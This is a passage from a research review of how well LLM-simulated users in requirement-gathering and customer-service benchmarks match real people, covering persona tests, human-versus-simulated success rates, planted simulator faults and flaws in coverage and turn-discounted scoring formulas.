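A faulty answer can therefore affect the score only through later questions. An assistant that gets a dismissive reply may drop a promising subject, end the interview early or waste turns asking again. Jin and colleagues do not measure the size of this effect. Rerunning the benchmark with every reply replaced by the same bland sentence could show it. If the scores barely changed, validating the simulated user would hardly matter for this benchmark, and the benchmark's validity would depend almost entirely on the judge.

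The answers matter much more in SciConvBench, where the final specification depends on them, as in the alloy case.

### Telling personas apart

The blind test in *Don't Guess, Just Ask* checks whether ReqClarifyBench's simulated user follows its assigned persona. Two annotators each labelled 180 conversations, 60 for each persona, and identified the persona correctly 95.8% of the time on average, or about 15 mistakes in 360 judgements. The kappa of 0.892 measures how closely the annotators agreed with each other, so unlike the kappa from the replay, it does not compare the simulated user with anyone.

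An exaggerated persona would do even better on this test, because a Mind Changer that reversed itself in every reply would be easier to label than a developer who changed one requirement halfway through. If annotators found the simulated users easier to label than the developers in SWE-chat, the personas would be exaggerated.

Exaggerating a persona's behavior would distort the scores, which depend heavily on the persona. The benchmark gives an assistant's final document 1 point for each requirement it covers, 0 for each it omits and −1 for each it violates, then takes the average. The six models averaged 0.61 with the Expert Nitpicker, 0.44 with the Mind Changer and 0.43 with the Vague Requester.

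The order of the models was much more stable. GPT-5.6-Sol came first with every persona, followed by Claude Opus 5, GLM-5.3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3-235B. At least for these six models and this score, the realism of the personas matters less to a reader who wants only the ranking.

### Comparing ratings of assistants

Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *SimulatorArena*, directly tested whether simulated users agree with real people about assistants. They paid 107 crowd workers to hold 909 conversations with nine assistants, 450 for help with a maths problem and 459 for help with writing a document. The workers chose their own problem or topic, and the conversations averaged over 20 minutes. Afterwards each worker rated the assistant from 1 to 10. Collecting the data cost about $10,000.

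The researchers then had GPT-4o replace the workers in conversations with the same assistants, and used GPT-4o again to rate the assistants on the same scale. To reduce the noise in individual ratings, they grouped the conversations by assistant and by problem difficulty or document type, which gave 27 groups for each task. They compared the human and simulated ratings of these groups using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated.

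With only basic information about the task, the simulated user reached a correlation of 0.61 for tutoring and 0.55 for document writing. Its messages were polite and long, averaging about 90 words in tutoring, compared with 16 for people. The researchers then gave it a profile of the person it was replacing, which GPT-4o had extracted from that person's real conversation. Depending on the version, the profile covered what the person knew or preferred, how they wrote, and how they interacted, such as whether they asked for clarification. With the best profile for each task, the correlations rose to 0.77 and 0.70.

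Describing only a person's writing style had little effect on the correlation. In tutoring, the best profile described only how the person interacted, including how long their messages were. These results are the best evidence that builders should care more about what a simulated user does than about its grammar.

Part of the remaining gap comes from using GPT-4o as the rater. When it rated real people's conversations, its ratings correlated with theirs at 0.83 for tutoring and 0.89 for document writing. Replacing the people with simulated users therefore lowered the correlation by about 0.06 for tutoring and 0.19 for document writing.

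The choice of assistants also makes a correlation like 0.70 easier to reach. In document writing, people gave similar ratings to all the assistants except two small Phi-3 models, which they liked less. These two account for six of the 27 groups. If people ranked all six last, a simulated user that also put them last but otherwise ranked at random would reach a correlation of about 0.52 on average, nearly as high as the 0.55 of the simulated user without a profile. A correlation that includes two weak assistants is therefore little evidence that a simulated user can compare strong ones.

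A student who makes no progress with a poor tutor will appear in the transcript to understand little. If the profile describes this as a trait of the student, the simulated student will also struggle with that tutor, and the ratings will agree partly because the profile already contained the result. Taking profiles from conversations with a different tutor would avoid this.

Real people also vary in how they rate the same assistant and how well they do with it. Dou and colleagues found 186 pairs of workers who had written about the same topic with the same assistant. In 42% of these pairs, the two ratings of the interaction differed by more than one point. In tutoring, the ratings differed by that much in 56% of 34 such pairs, and in about a third of the 34, one worker reached the right answer and the other did not. A handful of human sessions per assistant therefore can't settle whether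 a simulated user ranks assistants correctly.

### A good assistant and a deliberately bad one

A simulated user might react as people do to the assistants its builders had, but react wrongly to a new one. *ConvApparel* (Meshi, Balog and colleagues, 2026) tested this with two shopping assistants. One was helpful, and the other was instructed to be confusing and go off on tangents, and searched a deliberately degraded catalogue. In the study, 897 people shopped for clothes in 4,146 conversations, about a fifth of them with the bad assistant. People reported more frustration (0.16 against 0.06) and less satisfaction (0.23 against 0.38) with the bad assistant than with the helpful one.

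The researchers built three simulated users from Google's Gemini models. The first had only written instructions, including one to quit if it became too annoyed. The second also saw three similar human conversations before each reply, and the third was fine-tuned on the human conversations. For the main test, the second and third learned only from conversations with the good assistant and then talked to the bad one.

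Two of the simulated users became more frustrated, asked for more clarification and accepted fewer recommendations, as people had. The one given only instructions hardly adapted. Meshi and Goldman (2026) describe it as "unnaturally polite and patient" in *ConvApparel*, a shorter account for Google's research blog.

Nearly all simulated users in requirements benchmarks run on written instructions alone. If they are just as patient, the benchmarks understate the difference between good and bad interviewers. The study does not test this directly, since it covers only clothes shopping and one kind of bad assistant, and does not measure how the simulated users would rank assistants.

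The wording check was less useful because all three simulated users failed it. Meshi and colleagues trained a classifier to tell human conversations from simulated ones, and it was right 99% of the time. On average, it gave the simulated conversations a 0.004 probability of being human, whichever simulated user had produced them. Even a simple classifier that used only single words and pairs of words was right 92% of the time. The scores therefore did not reflect that two of the simulated users reacted to the bad assistant much more like people than the third did.

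A Gemini model that had not been trained for the same task was right only 57% of the time. If builders ask a language model without such training whether their simulated user sounds human, a positive answer may therefore be very weak evidence that it does.

A language model also judges user satisfaction poorly. Its estimates correlated only weakly with the shoppers' own reports, with a Kendall's tau (a measure of how closely two rankings agree) of about 0.17. Human observers who read the transcripts did no better. Much of what a customer feels never appears in the text, so a benchmark that scores "user satisfaction" from transcripts measures an observer's impression of it.

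### Planting known faults

All these checks assume that a bad simulated user would fail them. In November 2026, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues tested that assumption in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* by breaking a simulated user on purpose. They started from real sessions in which people worked with AI assistants on web apps, games, designs and other products. For each session, they gave a simulated user a profile of the original person and had it work with an assistant on the same request. They then reran the simulated session with one fault added.

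Researchers planted ten faults in a simulated user. One made it favour a particular assistant, excusing its errors and accepting imperfect work. Others made it approve broken products, stop too early, reveal all its requirements at the start, pursue a different goal or forget its constraints. The researchers counted a fault as detected if the faulty runs scored reliably lower on at least one measure in an evaluation suite.

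Even under this generous rule, the measures adapted from SimulatorArena and from SWE-Together each detected only six of the ten faults, those from VISTA detected five, and Sim2Real's detected none. All four existing suites missed favouritism towards one assistant, although it changed the assistants' scores and ranks.

Favouritism is hard to see because each conversation can look normal on its own, as some real people are warm and forgiving. It shows only when one compares how the same user treats different assistants, and most measures score conversations or users without this comparison. It is also plausible in practice because language models sometimes prefer their own output, and a benchmark may well use one company's model both as the simulated user and as one of the assistants.

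Some measures gave higher scores to faulty conversations. When the researchers compared samples of sound conversations with samples in which the user approved broken work, VISTA's best measure scored the faulty sample higher about 99% of the time, since a user who approves everything is very consistent.

The researchers' normal simulated user talked for longer than real people did, so stopping its conversations early brought some of their measures closer to the human values without making the simulated user more realistic. Simulated and human averages can therefore match because two errors have cancelled out.

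The researchers' new suite detected all ten faults, but they designed it with these faults in view, and it detected some only narrowly. It caught favouritism because the match between the simulated ranking of assistants and a reference ranking fell by 0.04. With SimulatorArena, the match fell by 0.03, which counted as a miss because the margin of error included zero. The new suite is also poor at identifying individual bad conversations. When the threshold let through 5% of the runs with faults in the user's goal, constraints, manner, language or role, the suite's best measure kept only 10% of the sound runs.

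One published example shows how hard it is to say what counts as a fault. A person who wanted to start a YouTube channel chose the theme "Alternate History and Future Worlds". The simulated user, working with a different run of an assistant, chose internet mysteries. The simulated user got full marks from VISTA and SWE-Together for keeping to its goal, while the new suite recorded a major change of goal. But the person had not asked for alternate history in the opening request. They chose it after the assistant made suggestions, and might have chosen something else if the suggestions had been different. As in the earlier interviews with fictional customers, some requirements emerge during the conversation, so one transcript cannot show what the same person would have wanted in another.

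In a second, clearer example, the same kind of request was for a channel logo and banner. One assistant delivered image files and another delivered only prompts for making the images elsewhere. A simulated user with no planted fault called both results "perfect".

Zhou and colleagues also compared six simulated users on 351 real sessions. SimulatorArena's simulated user ranked nine assistants most like people did, with a Kendall's tau of 0.67. This is equivalent to putting 30 of the 36 possible pairs of assistants in the same order as people and reversing 6. A profile-based simulated user running on Claude Sonnet 5 matched people's behaviour more closely, both across the whole group and within single sessions, but its ranking of the assistants was less accurate, with a tau of 0.44, equivalent to 26 pairs in the right order and 10 reversed.

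### An order for the checks

Someone building a benchmark can run the cheap checks first and save the human participants for a simulated user that has passed them.

1. Find out how the simulated user's answers reach the score. Run two or three assistants normally, then again with every answer replaced by a neutral sentence. If the scores hardly change, check the judge before spending money on the simulated user.

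2. Test obedience with the whole system running, including the judge if it supplies the relevance labels. Prepare questions that match one requirement, several or none, and repeat some of them. Count how often the simulated user withholds something it should release and how often it reveals too much.

3. Try assistants whose order is already known, such as a competent interviewer, the same model told to ask vague questions, and one that repeats itself. Kruff, Kreutz and colleagues (2025), in *Sim4IA-Bench*, list a similar method for search systems, in which a simulated user has to reproduce an expected pattern of performance. Read the transcripts as well, to see whether the simulated user ever loses patience.

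4. Replay real interviews, using the benchmark's own labels instead of human ones. Report missed and premature disclosures separately, because they push scores in different directions. Interviews with people who actually wanted the product are better than role-play, though harder to get.

5. Have people take the customer's part in live conversations with several assistants, as researchers have done with τ-bench. Include assistants of similar strength, and use enough people per assistant to average out their disagreements. People who play from the hidden specification allow a direct comparison of scores. People with projects of their own have no hidden specification to mark against, but they can judge whether the assistant's final document describes what they want.

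6. Plant faults and repeat the checks. One fault should make the simulated user give fuller answers to a single assistant. If that assistant rises in the ranking and no check notices, the benchmark has no protection against the same bias arising by accident.

The first three checks don't need human participants, so a builder can repeat them whenever they change the model used as the simulated user or the judge.

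## How simulated and human users differ, and what that does to scores

Two studies from early 2026 measured how much scores on τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, change when people replace the simulated customer. Both used the benchmark's usual scoring, which checks the final state of a database, so the test of success is the same whoever plays the customer.

In both studies, the customers know their goals before the conversation starts. In one task, the customer has to exchange a keyboard for one with clicky switches and a thermostat for one that works with Google Home, or only the thermostat if the shop has no suitable keyboard. The customer may forget to mention something but never has to work out what to want. People who ask for a new website or app often do have to work this out, so not every result from these studies applies to requirement gathering.

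### The same 165 tasks with people and with 31 models

For *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) recruited 451 people in the United States to play the customers in all 165 τ-bench tasks. Three separate groups each covered every task, which gave 495 conversations. The participants read a task card, chatted with an assistant running on GPT-5.2, and then rated it in a survey. The researchers also had 31 language models play the same customers with the same assistant.

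The assistant succeeded in 63.6% of the conversations with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose models simulating users, reaching 77.8% with the most favourable one. The human figure has a standard error of about 2 points, so chance does not explain the 14-point gap, although 77.8% is the highest of many results. Four models trained specifically to imitate users or sound human led to lower success rates than people did. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' trouble following the task cards, since these models did not behave much like people either.

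The gap may be wider for ordinary customers, since a real shop also has to serve people who would have been screened out of the study. The researchers used GPT-5 to screen the human conversations and kept only those in which the participant had followed the card and answered the survey carefully.

Simulated customers are easier to serve, and the transcripts suggest this is because they write fuller messages and give information sooner. In one task, a person returning an air purifier typed only "Daiki Johnson 80273" when the assistant asked for a name and postcode, and needed eight turns to finish. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, answered in full sentences, said at once that it did not remember the order number, and finished in three turns. Across all the tasks, 29% of people's messages had at most three words, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's. People used polite words in 15% of their messages,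 and GPT-4o in 49%. In a smaller comparison on 50 tasks, GPT-5-mini put 43% of its words into its first two messages, compared with 32% for people.

The simulated customers also rarely objected. When the assistant opened the wrong flight booking, one person replied "Wrong reservation" and then repeated it. In the same task, GPT-4o, playing the customer, apologised, asked for help finding the right booking, and had the assistant add three bags to the wrong one. The researchers counted angry words and changes of plan across all of a customer's messages, without checking whether the assistant had just made a mistake. So they know that simulated customers complain less overall, but not how often they fail to object to a particular error.

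In the survey, GPT-5.1 rated the human conversations more generously than the participants did. Its average rating of how human the assistant seemed was higher by more than half the scale, and its overall score was higher by 18% of the scale. But it was slightly stricter about whether the assistant had completed the task. The participants considered the task done in 70.6% of the conversations that τ-bench's automatic check had marked as failed. Some may have accepted a reasonable alternative that the check does not recognise, and others may have been satisfied with the wrong order.

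### What the similarity index measures

Zhou and colleagues combine these comparisons into the User-Sim Index, the average of six scores out of 100. Four of the scores compare how often people and simulated users show various behaviours. If the human figure for a behaviour is *H* and the simulated figure is *M*, the score is

100 × 2 min(*M*, *H*) / (*M* + *H*).

For politeness, the figures are 15.3% for people and 49.0% for GPT-4o, so the score is 100 × (2 × 15.3)/(15.3 + 49.0), or about 48. Of the other two scores, one compares survey ratings and the other compares the assistant's success rates on tasks of similar difficulty.

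People, compared with other people, score 92.7. The best simulated user, which ran on DeepSeek-V3.1, scores 76.0. The published scores show where the difference of 16.7 points comes from:

| Component | People | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Points of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communication style | 87.4 | 45.1 | 7.1 |
| Survey ratings | 97.4 | 74.3 | 3.9 |
| Clarification and doubt | 88.0 | 74.5 | 2.3 |
| Amount of information per message | 97.9 | 86.6 | 1.9 |
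| Reaction to errors | 93.5 | 87.6 | 1.0 |
| Assistant's success rates | 91.9 | 88.1 | 0.6 |

Style, which includes details such as how often a message contains a long dash, accounts for over 40% of the gap. Success rates account for the least, although they matter most to anyone using a benchmark score as a forecast. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet simulated the users, success rates matched the human ones as closely as one group of people matched another, yet its index was only 60.3. A builder who picked the model with the highest index would mostly be selecting for phrasing.

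Choosing the most capable model does not reliably help either. Claude Opus 4 scored 59.2 on the index, while the much smaller GPT-4o-mini scored 72.1.

The researchers also tried to close the gap by telling GPT-5-mini, on the 50 tasks, to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express doubt, push back and show frustration after errors. Polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for people on those tasks. But expressions of doubt rose from 7% to 13%, further from the 6% for people, and emotional words became rarer instead of more common. The index fell from 70.9 to 64.6, and the average mismatch in success rates grew from 18 to 29 points. This was one prompt on a small set of tasks, so a better prompt might work. But the result shows that a persona written from a list of human traits can make a simulated user less like people, even when the list comes from a careful study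 of people.

### Participants in four countries

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, began by changing only the model that played the customer. Their assistant, GPT-4o, solved 67.0% of the 115 retail tasks when Claude Sonnet 3.7 was the customer and 75.9% when Sonnet 4.5 was. With GPT-4o or Kimi K2 Thinking as the customer, the rate was in between. Each figure is an average of three runs, which varied too little to explain the nine-point difference. The researchers could not tell whether Sonnet 4.5 was a more capable customer or its training data had included the tasks.

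The researchers then recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The participants formed nine groups by country, age and variety of English. Eight groups had about 40 people and one had 22. Each person carried out four of 18 retail tasks with GPT-4o as the assistant.

The researchers had chosen the 18 tasks by running GPT-4o as both assistant and customer five times on each retail task. They took three tasks it never solved, three it solved once, and so on up to three it solved every time. This selection fixed the simulated success rate on the 18 tasks at 50%.

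With American participants, the assistant succeeded 45.2% of the time, close to 50%. The differences between simulated and human users were larger at particular levels of difficulty. The assistant succeeded with 30.8% of people on the three tasks it had never solved with a simulated customer, and with only 39.0% on the three it had solved in three of five simulated runs. Seshadri and colleagues conclude that simulation gives assistants scores that are too low on hard tasks and too high on moderate ones.

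Chance may explain part of the first result. A task with a true success rate of 20% will fail five times in a row about a third of the time (0.8⁵ = 0.33), so some tasks were probably in the "never solved" group by chance. A new set of simulated runs would then also have solved some of them. The researchers later reran the 18 tasks with a simulated customer told to be less polite, and 11 tasks moved to a different difficulty level. They take this as a sign that difficulty depends on the prompt. But for any task with a true success rate between 20% and 80%, two sets of five runs will have different numbers of successes 68% to 75% of the time even if nothing has changed.

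The overestimate on moderate tasks is harder to explain this way. The average retail task had a simulated success rate of about 68%, so tasks selected for a rate of 60% should, if anything, have scored slightly higher in a second set of runs, but with people they scored 21 points lower. This result comes from only three tasks, so one unusual task could account for much of the difference.

### Whose English the simulated customer matches

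The largest differences were between groups of Americans. The assistant succeeded with 50.6% of speakers of Standard American English (SAE) and 39.4% of speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE). Among people aged 55 and over, the figures were 52.1% and 33.4%, though the second comes from a group of 22. The gap between the dialects remained when the researchers controlled for age, education and experience with AI. But they recruited only White speakers of SAE and only Black speakers of AAVE, so other differences between the two groups may also have contributed.

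The simulated customer's success rate of 50% is almost exactly the rate for speakers of Standard American English, but a developer who relied on it would have overestimated the success of vernacular speakers by 11 points. The average error across levels of difficulty is also larger for the vernacular, at 20.3 points compared with 11.7 for the standard variety.

Among participants aged 18 to 34, success rates were 46.2% in India, 43.5% in Kenya and 43.7% in Nigeria, differences small enough that they could be due to chance. The simulated customer's average error was larger for the Indian participants (18.9 points) than for young speakers of Standard American English (13.0 points).

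Giving the simulated customer a local name and city did not solve the problem. The error shrank by 7.9 points for India, grew by 8.6 for Kenya and hardly changed for Nigeria. The transcripts contained no obvious local expressions that might have explained these differences.

Conversations with simulated and human customers also failed for different reasons. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations of each kind and decided who was at fault. They blamed the assistant alone in 22 of the simulated conversations and the customer alone in 18, compared with 11 and 28 when the customers were human. The human customers misread the task, left parts out or said something ambiguous. A developer who used only simulated failures to decide what to fix would see too few of these misunderstandings. An assistant could prevent some of them by checking what it had understood.

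Neither study shows whether people and simulated users would rank several assistants the same way, because each study used only one assistant with its human participants. Zhou and colleagues also ran five of their simulated users with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the assistant, and the order of the five barely changed, but that result ranks simulated users rather than assistants.

### Which differences should carry over to requirement gathering

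Simulated users will probably be just as polite and even-tempered in requirements benchmarks, because their manner seems to come from the language models and not from the retail setting. In ConvApparel, where the task was choosing clothes, the simulated shoppers that worked from written instructions alone were just as patient. A requirements benchmark with such a user will rarely test whether an assistant can interpret a three-word answer or keep an irritated customer talking.

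Early disclosure depends more on the benchmark's rules. The simulated customer in τ-bench can mention anything on its task card, and the simulated user in SciConvBench could reveal anything in the specification. ReqElicitGym's simulated user sees too little of the specification to reveal much. An early answer helps the assistant's score in τ-bench, but in SciConvBench it can lower the score by preventing a grounded resolution, as it could have in the alloy case.

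Simulated users rarely push back, which could do more damage in requirement gathering than in customer service. An analyst often summarises what the customer seems to want and relies on the customer to object. If a simulated user politely accepts a wrong summary, the error goes into the specification. But a simulated user with the full specification in its prompt can check the summary against it line by line, which a real customer cannot do. The τ-bench studies do not show which effect is stronger.

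Generous ratings matter only to benchmarks that ask the user for an opinion. SciConvBench, ReqElicitGym and ReqClarifyBench score against a list of requirements instead.

The 14-point gap in success rates is unlikely to be the same size in requirements benchmarks, and even its direction is uncertain. A simulated user with a complete specification can answer most sensible questions, while a person may not know, may guess, or may change their mind after thinking about it, which would make simulation too easy. But simulation would be too hard if the simulated user leaves out useful information, since most requirements benchmarks forbid it to volunteer anything and real customers who care about a project often bring up things nobody asked about.

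*Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) compares human and simulated users on tasks with less definite goals. In the study, 146 people held 2,124 conversations with AI assistants to plan a trip, plan a meal, choose a gift or learn a skill. They described their own tastes and habits beforehand, could refuse a task that did not fit their lives, and stopped when they were satisfied. In another 1,856 conversations, language models played users with invented profiles.

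Except when choosing a gift, the simulated users were more likely than people to ask for a complete plan at the start. People more often worked towards one in steps, adjusting their requests as they saw the assistant's suggestions. If people approach a software project in the same way, some of their requirements will appear only after the assistant has proposed something, as they did for the fictional customer in the experiment by Ferrari and colleagues. A simulated user that starts with a finished specification cannot reproduce this.

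The simulated users in this comparison always talked to GPT models, while people talked to randomly chosen GPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek models, and the two groups had different sets of tasks. Some of the difference in planning style may therefore come from the assistants or the tasks. The users were also asking for advice, whereas in a requirements interview the assistant asks most of the questions. The study supports the claim that people with loosely defined goals behave differently from simulated users, but it does not show how many points to add to or subtract from a requirements benchmark score.

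### What a difficult user does to the score

Persona experiments compare one kind of simulated user with another, so they show how much the choice of persona affects scores, but not which persona is realistic.

Ta and colleagues ran two assistants on RegretBench, with GPT-5 Nano playing a cooperative, a vague and a contradictory user. The assistant could ask at most five questions to find out which of several meanings the user intended. The overall score is 1 for the right meaning, minus penalties for the length of the assistant's messages and for unproductive exchanges.

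| Assistant | User | Average turns | Right meaning | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | Cooperative | 1.07 | 71.1% | 0.566 |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | Vague | 1.98 | 67.1% | 0.433 |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | Contradictory | 2.33 | 67.1% | 0.400 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Cooperative | 1.63 | 77.5% | 0.565 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Vague | 2.03 | 77.4% | 0.529 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Contradictory | 2.47 | 76.9% | 0.490 |

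Qwen asked the vague user almost twice as many questions as the cooperative user, but found the right meaning less often. Llama also asked the vague user more questions, but its accuracy hardly fell. One possible reason is that Llama already asked the cooperative user more questions than Qwen did, so it may have been less likely to stop after the first reply.

Qwen's score fell by 0.132 with the vague user, mostly because the conversations were longer. The extra length accounts for 0.074 of the loss, lower accuracy for 0.040, and penalties for the remaining 0.018. Some of these penalties apply whenever the user gives an uncertain or contradictory reply. The assistant therefore loses some points because of the user's persona, however well it asks questions.

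Whether the benchmark distinguishes the two assistants also depends on the persona. Their overall scores differ by less than 0.001 with the cooperative user, but Llama leads by almost 0.1 with the vague user.

In ReqClarifyBench, the simulated user's persona can also change the gap between two assistants' scores, although all six assistants keep the same order under all three personas when the judge compares their final documents with the requirements. With the Expert Nitpicker, who gives detailed and consistent answers, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.442 and Qwen3-235B scored 0.424. With the Vague Requester, they scored 0.313 and 0.197. The gap grew from 0.018, small enough that a reader would call the models equal, to 0.116.

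The weakest assistant, Qwen3-235B, lost the largest share of its score. It kept only 46% of its Expert Nitpicker score with the Vague Requester and 53% with the Mind Changer, who revises the requirements along the way. GPT-5.6-Sol kept 81% and 78%.

*Don't Guess, Just Ask* also measured the share of questions that uncovered at least one requirement. The share averaged 45% with the Expert Nitpicker, 21% with the Mind Changer and 18% with the Vague Requester. The ranking of the assistants on this measure did change with the simulated user. Claude Opus 5, for example, was third with the Expert Nitpicker and fifth with the Vague Requester. A ranking can therefore be stable on one score and change on another, even when both scores come from the same conversations.

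Assistants also differed in how they reacted to unhelpful answers. GPT-5.6-Sol typically stopped after two or three rounds with the Expert Nitpicker but continued for 14 or 15 with the Vague Requester. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped after two or three rounds with every persona. A benchmark with only cooperative users would not have shown this difference.

GPT-5.6-Sol was the top-scoring assistant and also played all the users, so it may have interpreted the users' answers better than the other assistants did. This cannot fully explain its lead, because it also wrote the best documents when the assistants had only the opening request and could not ask questions. Rerunning the benchmark with another company's model as the user would show how much of the lead depends on using the same model in both roles.

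### Swapping the simulated user in SciConvBench

Somasekharan and colleagues ran such a swap in the 80-case test described earlier and kept Gemini 2.5 Pro as the assistant. The grounded rate ranged from 42.5% to 46.2%, a difference of only three cases, and the share of correct final specifications ranged from 72.5% to 78.8%, a difference of five. They conclude that their results are stable across simulated users.

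With only 80 cases, the test could easily miss an important effect. The standard error of a proportion *p* measured on *n* cases is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For a grounded rate of 45%, this is √(0.45 × 0.55/80), or 5.6 points, and for a final resolution rate of 76% it is 4.8 points. The observed differences are about one standard error, so they are compatible with no effect but also with a real effect of several points. A case-by-case comparison would be more precise because all three simulated users faced the same cases, but it can't be done from the published totals. A net gain of three cases could mean that three improved and none got worse, or that eleven improved and eight got worse.

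The larger problem is that only one assistant took part. A swap can change a ranking only if it helps some assistants more than others, and measuring that takes at least two. Even with a second assistant, 80 cases would be too few. The study would need to estimate how much the swap changes the gap between the two assistants, which combines four measured rates. If the rates are near 50% and the errors are independent, the standard error of that change is √(4 × 0.25/80), or about 11 percentage points. With all 1,142 cases, it would be about 3 points.

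The swap better supports a different claim, that assistants often reach correct specifications without raising every problem with the user. With each of the three simulated users, the final rate exceeded the grounded rate by at least 26 points. That gap is unusually large because the researchers chose the 80 cases to include a balanced share of silent resolutions. On the full benchmark, the gap averaged 8.2 points for missing information and 14.7 for contradictions.

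Gemini is the simulated user with the lowest grounded rate in the paper's text, but Sonnet is in its table. The most likely explanation is that the table's labels for the two were swapped. The text also gives Sonnet the smallest gap between final and grounded rates and Gemini the largest, and the table reverses this. In a separate test of different prompts, with Gemini as the user, the baseline figures are identical to those in the row labelled Sonnet. If the labels are wrong, the counts of silent resolutions among the 40 cases with missing information must be swapped too, giving 18 for Gemini as the user and 12 for Sonnet.

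### The case for repeatable comparison

Defenders of simulated users can argue that even unrealistic ones are useful for comparing assistants. If a benchmark inflates every assistant's score by ten points, it still ranks them correctly. Developers mostly want to know whether a new version is better than the last, so they need to test both with the same user. Zhou and colleagues, after documenting all the differences above, still recommend simulation for fast, repeatable experiments and broad comparisons of models.

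Human tests are also less precise than they may appear. If two assistants succeed with about 64% of people and differ by five points, each needs about 740 conversations for that difference to equal two standard errors. Zhou and colleagues collected 495 in total. At SimulatorArena's cost of roughly $11 per conversation, comparing one pair of assistants would cost about $16,000, and the developers would have to pay again after the next update.

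This defence depends on the simulated user's errors affecting all assistants about equally, which can be a risky assumption. In the persona experiments, changing the user from cooperative to vague lowered Qwen 3.5 Flash's score by 0.132 and Llama 4 Maverick's by 0.036, a difference that a test with only cooperative users would miss. The six assistants in ReqClarifyBench kept the same order after the same kind of change, but most of their scores were further apart to begin with. Comparisons are most reliable when the score gap is large, or when they are between two versions of one assistant that behave similarly with difficult users.

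Zhou and colleagues propose that developers use simulated users to compare many assistants, then have people repeat a smaller set of tasks that covers every subject area and includes both easy and hard cases. Developers would report whether the ranking and main conclusions held. Agreement among several different simulated users can add confidence that a result does not depend on one model or prompt, but it cannot replace the human check, because the simulated users may all be equally polite and patient.

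A small human sample can confirm a 20-point lead but not a five-point one. If two assistants are that close and their ranking changes with the persona, the benchmark should report a tie.

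## Scoring the questions and the final specification

Two benchmarks can rank the same two interviews in opposite orders, even when the simulated user behaves identically, because they measure different things. Some count the questions that address a hidden requirement, some check only the end result, and some also penalize longer conversations.

### Counting useful questions

The main score in ReqElicitGym measures coverage, the share of hidden requirements the assistant uncovers. Jin and colleagues tested seven models from around the start of 2026, and the best, DeepSeek V3.2, scored 0.32. It uncovered 48% of interaction requirements and 46% of content requirements, but only 1% of visual style requirements, and no other model did better on style. Since roughly a third of the requirements concern style, this weakness keeps every model's coverage below about two-thirds. Oddly, assistants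 with up to 20 turns to ask about a website almost never uncover anything about how it should look. The judge may be failing to match questions about appearance to the list of hidden requirements.

Benchmarks differ in when they count a requirement as covered. *FDE-Bench* (2026), which tests assistants on vague business requests, gives credit for any question that could draw out a requirement, even if the customer never states it or the assistant never uses it. *ClarEval* (Li, Wu and Chang, 2026) counts a missing premise only after the assistant has successfully clarified it.

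SciConvBench reports coverage as *clarification recall*, along with *clarification precision*, the share of the assistant's questions that target a planted gap or contradiction. Precision is needed because an assistant could reach full coverage by asking a very long list of questions.

Several benchmarks combine precision *P* and recall *R* into one number, F1 = 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*). *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) uses it to test whether agents know when to ask for help, because F1 is low if either precision or recall is low. Suppose an assistant asks 50 questions and uncovers all six hidden requirements. Its recall is 1, but its precision is 6/50, so its F1 is 0.21.

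However, two assistants with opposite faults can get similar F1 scores. *CONTRA* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ways of getting coding agents to ask better questions on 419 incomplete programming tasks and 80 complete ones. GPT-5.5 with plain instructions had a precision of 59% and a recall of 15%, so it asked few questions, but most were good. GPT-5-mini with an older method, ClarifyGPT, had a precision of 14% and a recall of 37%, so it asked too many questions, and most were poor. Their F1 scores were 24% and 20%.

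Jin and colleagues also calculate precision separately for questions that probe for new information and questions that clarify something already mentioned. For GPT-5.2 without explicit reasoning, they report 22% for probing questions and 4% for clarifying ones. These figures cover only 437 questions, but the 101 interviews averaged 19.98 turns each, or about 2,000 turns in total. If the other turns uncovered nothing, fewer than 5% of GPT-5.2's turns were useful.

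### Rewarding early questions

An assistant that asks its best questions first wastes less of the user's time and loses less if the user leaves. Jin and colleagues measure this with the turn-discounted key question rate, which they took from work on code generation. A hit on turn *i* is worth 1/log₂(*i* + 1), so later hits are worth less. The score divides the value of the assistant's hits by the value of a perfect interview of the same length:

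rate = [Σ *h*ᵢ / log₂(*i* + 1), for *i* = 1 to *n*] ÷ [Σ 1 / log₂(*i* + 1), for *i* = 1 to min(*n*, *K*)]

Here *n* is the number of turns before the assistant stops asking, *K* is the number of hidden requirements, and *h*ᵢ is 1 if turn *i* hits a requirement not yet uncovered and 0 otherwise.

With six hidden requirements, hits on the first six turns are worth 1, 0.631, 0.5, 0.431, 0.387 and 0.356, or 3.305 in total. An assistant that asks one good question and stops gets 1 out of a possible 1 for a one-turn interview, so it scores 1.0 with a coverage of 1/6. An assistant that asks six questions and hits on turns 1, 2, 4 and 6 gets 1 + 0.631 + 0.431 + 0.356 = 2.418 out of a possible 3.305, so it scores 0.73 with a coverage of 4/6.

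The assistant that learned four times as much gets the lower score because the divisor depends on when the assistant stops. After a hit on the first turn, the score is 1.0, and no further question can raise it. A second hit leaves it unchanged, and a miss on the second turn lowers it to 1/1.631, or 0.61. The divisor stops growing after *K* turns, so later misses don't lower the score.

The formula comes from search engine evaluation, where this problem does not arise. In the standard version, which *Beyond Retrieval* (2026) uses for code search, the divisor depends on a cut-off that the evaluator chooses, such as the top ten results, so a search engine cannot improve its score by returning a shorter list. Always dividing by the value of *K* perfect turns would fix the interview version too. The assistant that stopped would then score 1/3.305, or 0.30, and the other would keep its 0.73.

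ClarEval's *average turns to clarify* has a similar weakness. It averages the turn numbers on which the assistant clarified something and ignores everything the assistant never clarified. Runs in which the assistant clarified nothing are excluded from the average.

| Measure | One hit, then stops | Hits on turns 1, 2, 4 and 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 0.17 | 0.67 |
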